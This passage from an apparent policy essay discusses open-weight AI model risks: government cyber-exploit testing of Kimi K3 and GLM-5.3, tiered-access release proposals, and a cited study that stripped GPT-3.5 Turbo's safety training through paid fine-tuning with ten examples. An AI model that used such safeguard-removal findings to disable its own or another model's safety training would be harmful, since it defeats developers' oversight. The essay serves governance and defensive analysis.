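The urgency of the danger depends on the model, and a reassuring result for one open model is little evidence about the next. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models. It failed to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The DeepLearning.AI article cites this as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But it also covers GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced only weeks later and which did far better than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.AI's tests.

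Supporters of openness also point out that closed models can be modified. Gomes cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. Restricting open weights would not fix this weakness, and a developer that sells fine-tuning should test its model as though customers will try to misuse the service. Open and closed models carry similar risks during fine-tuning, but the risks differ afterwards because OpenAI could delete the modified model, while the developer of an open model would probably never learn that a modified version existed.

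Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, with public weights only where the developer has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Under this scheme, a developer could host a model first, run worst-case fine-tuning, and publish the weights if the results left a sufficient safety margin. But no common standard binds developers. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish, which gives the more cautious company less reason to keep its own weights private.
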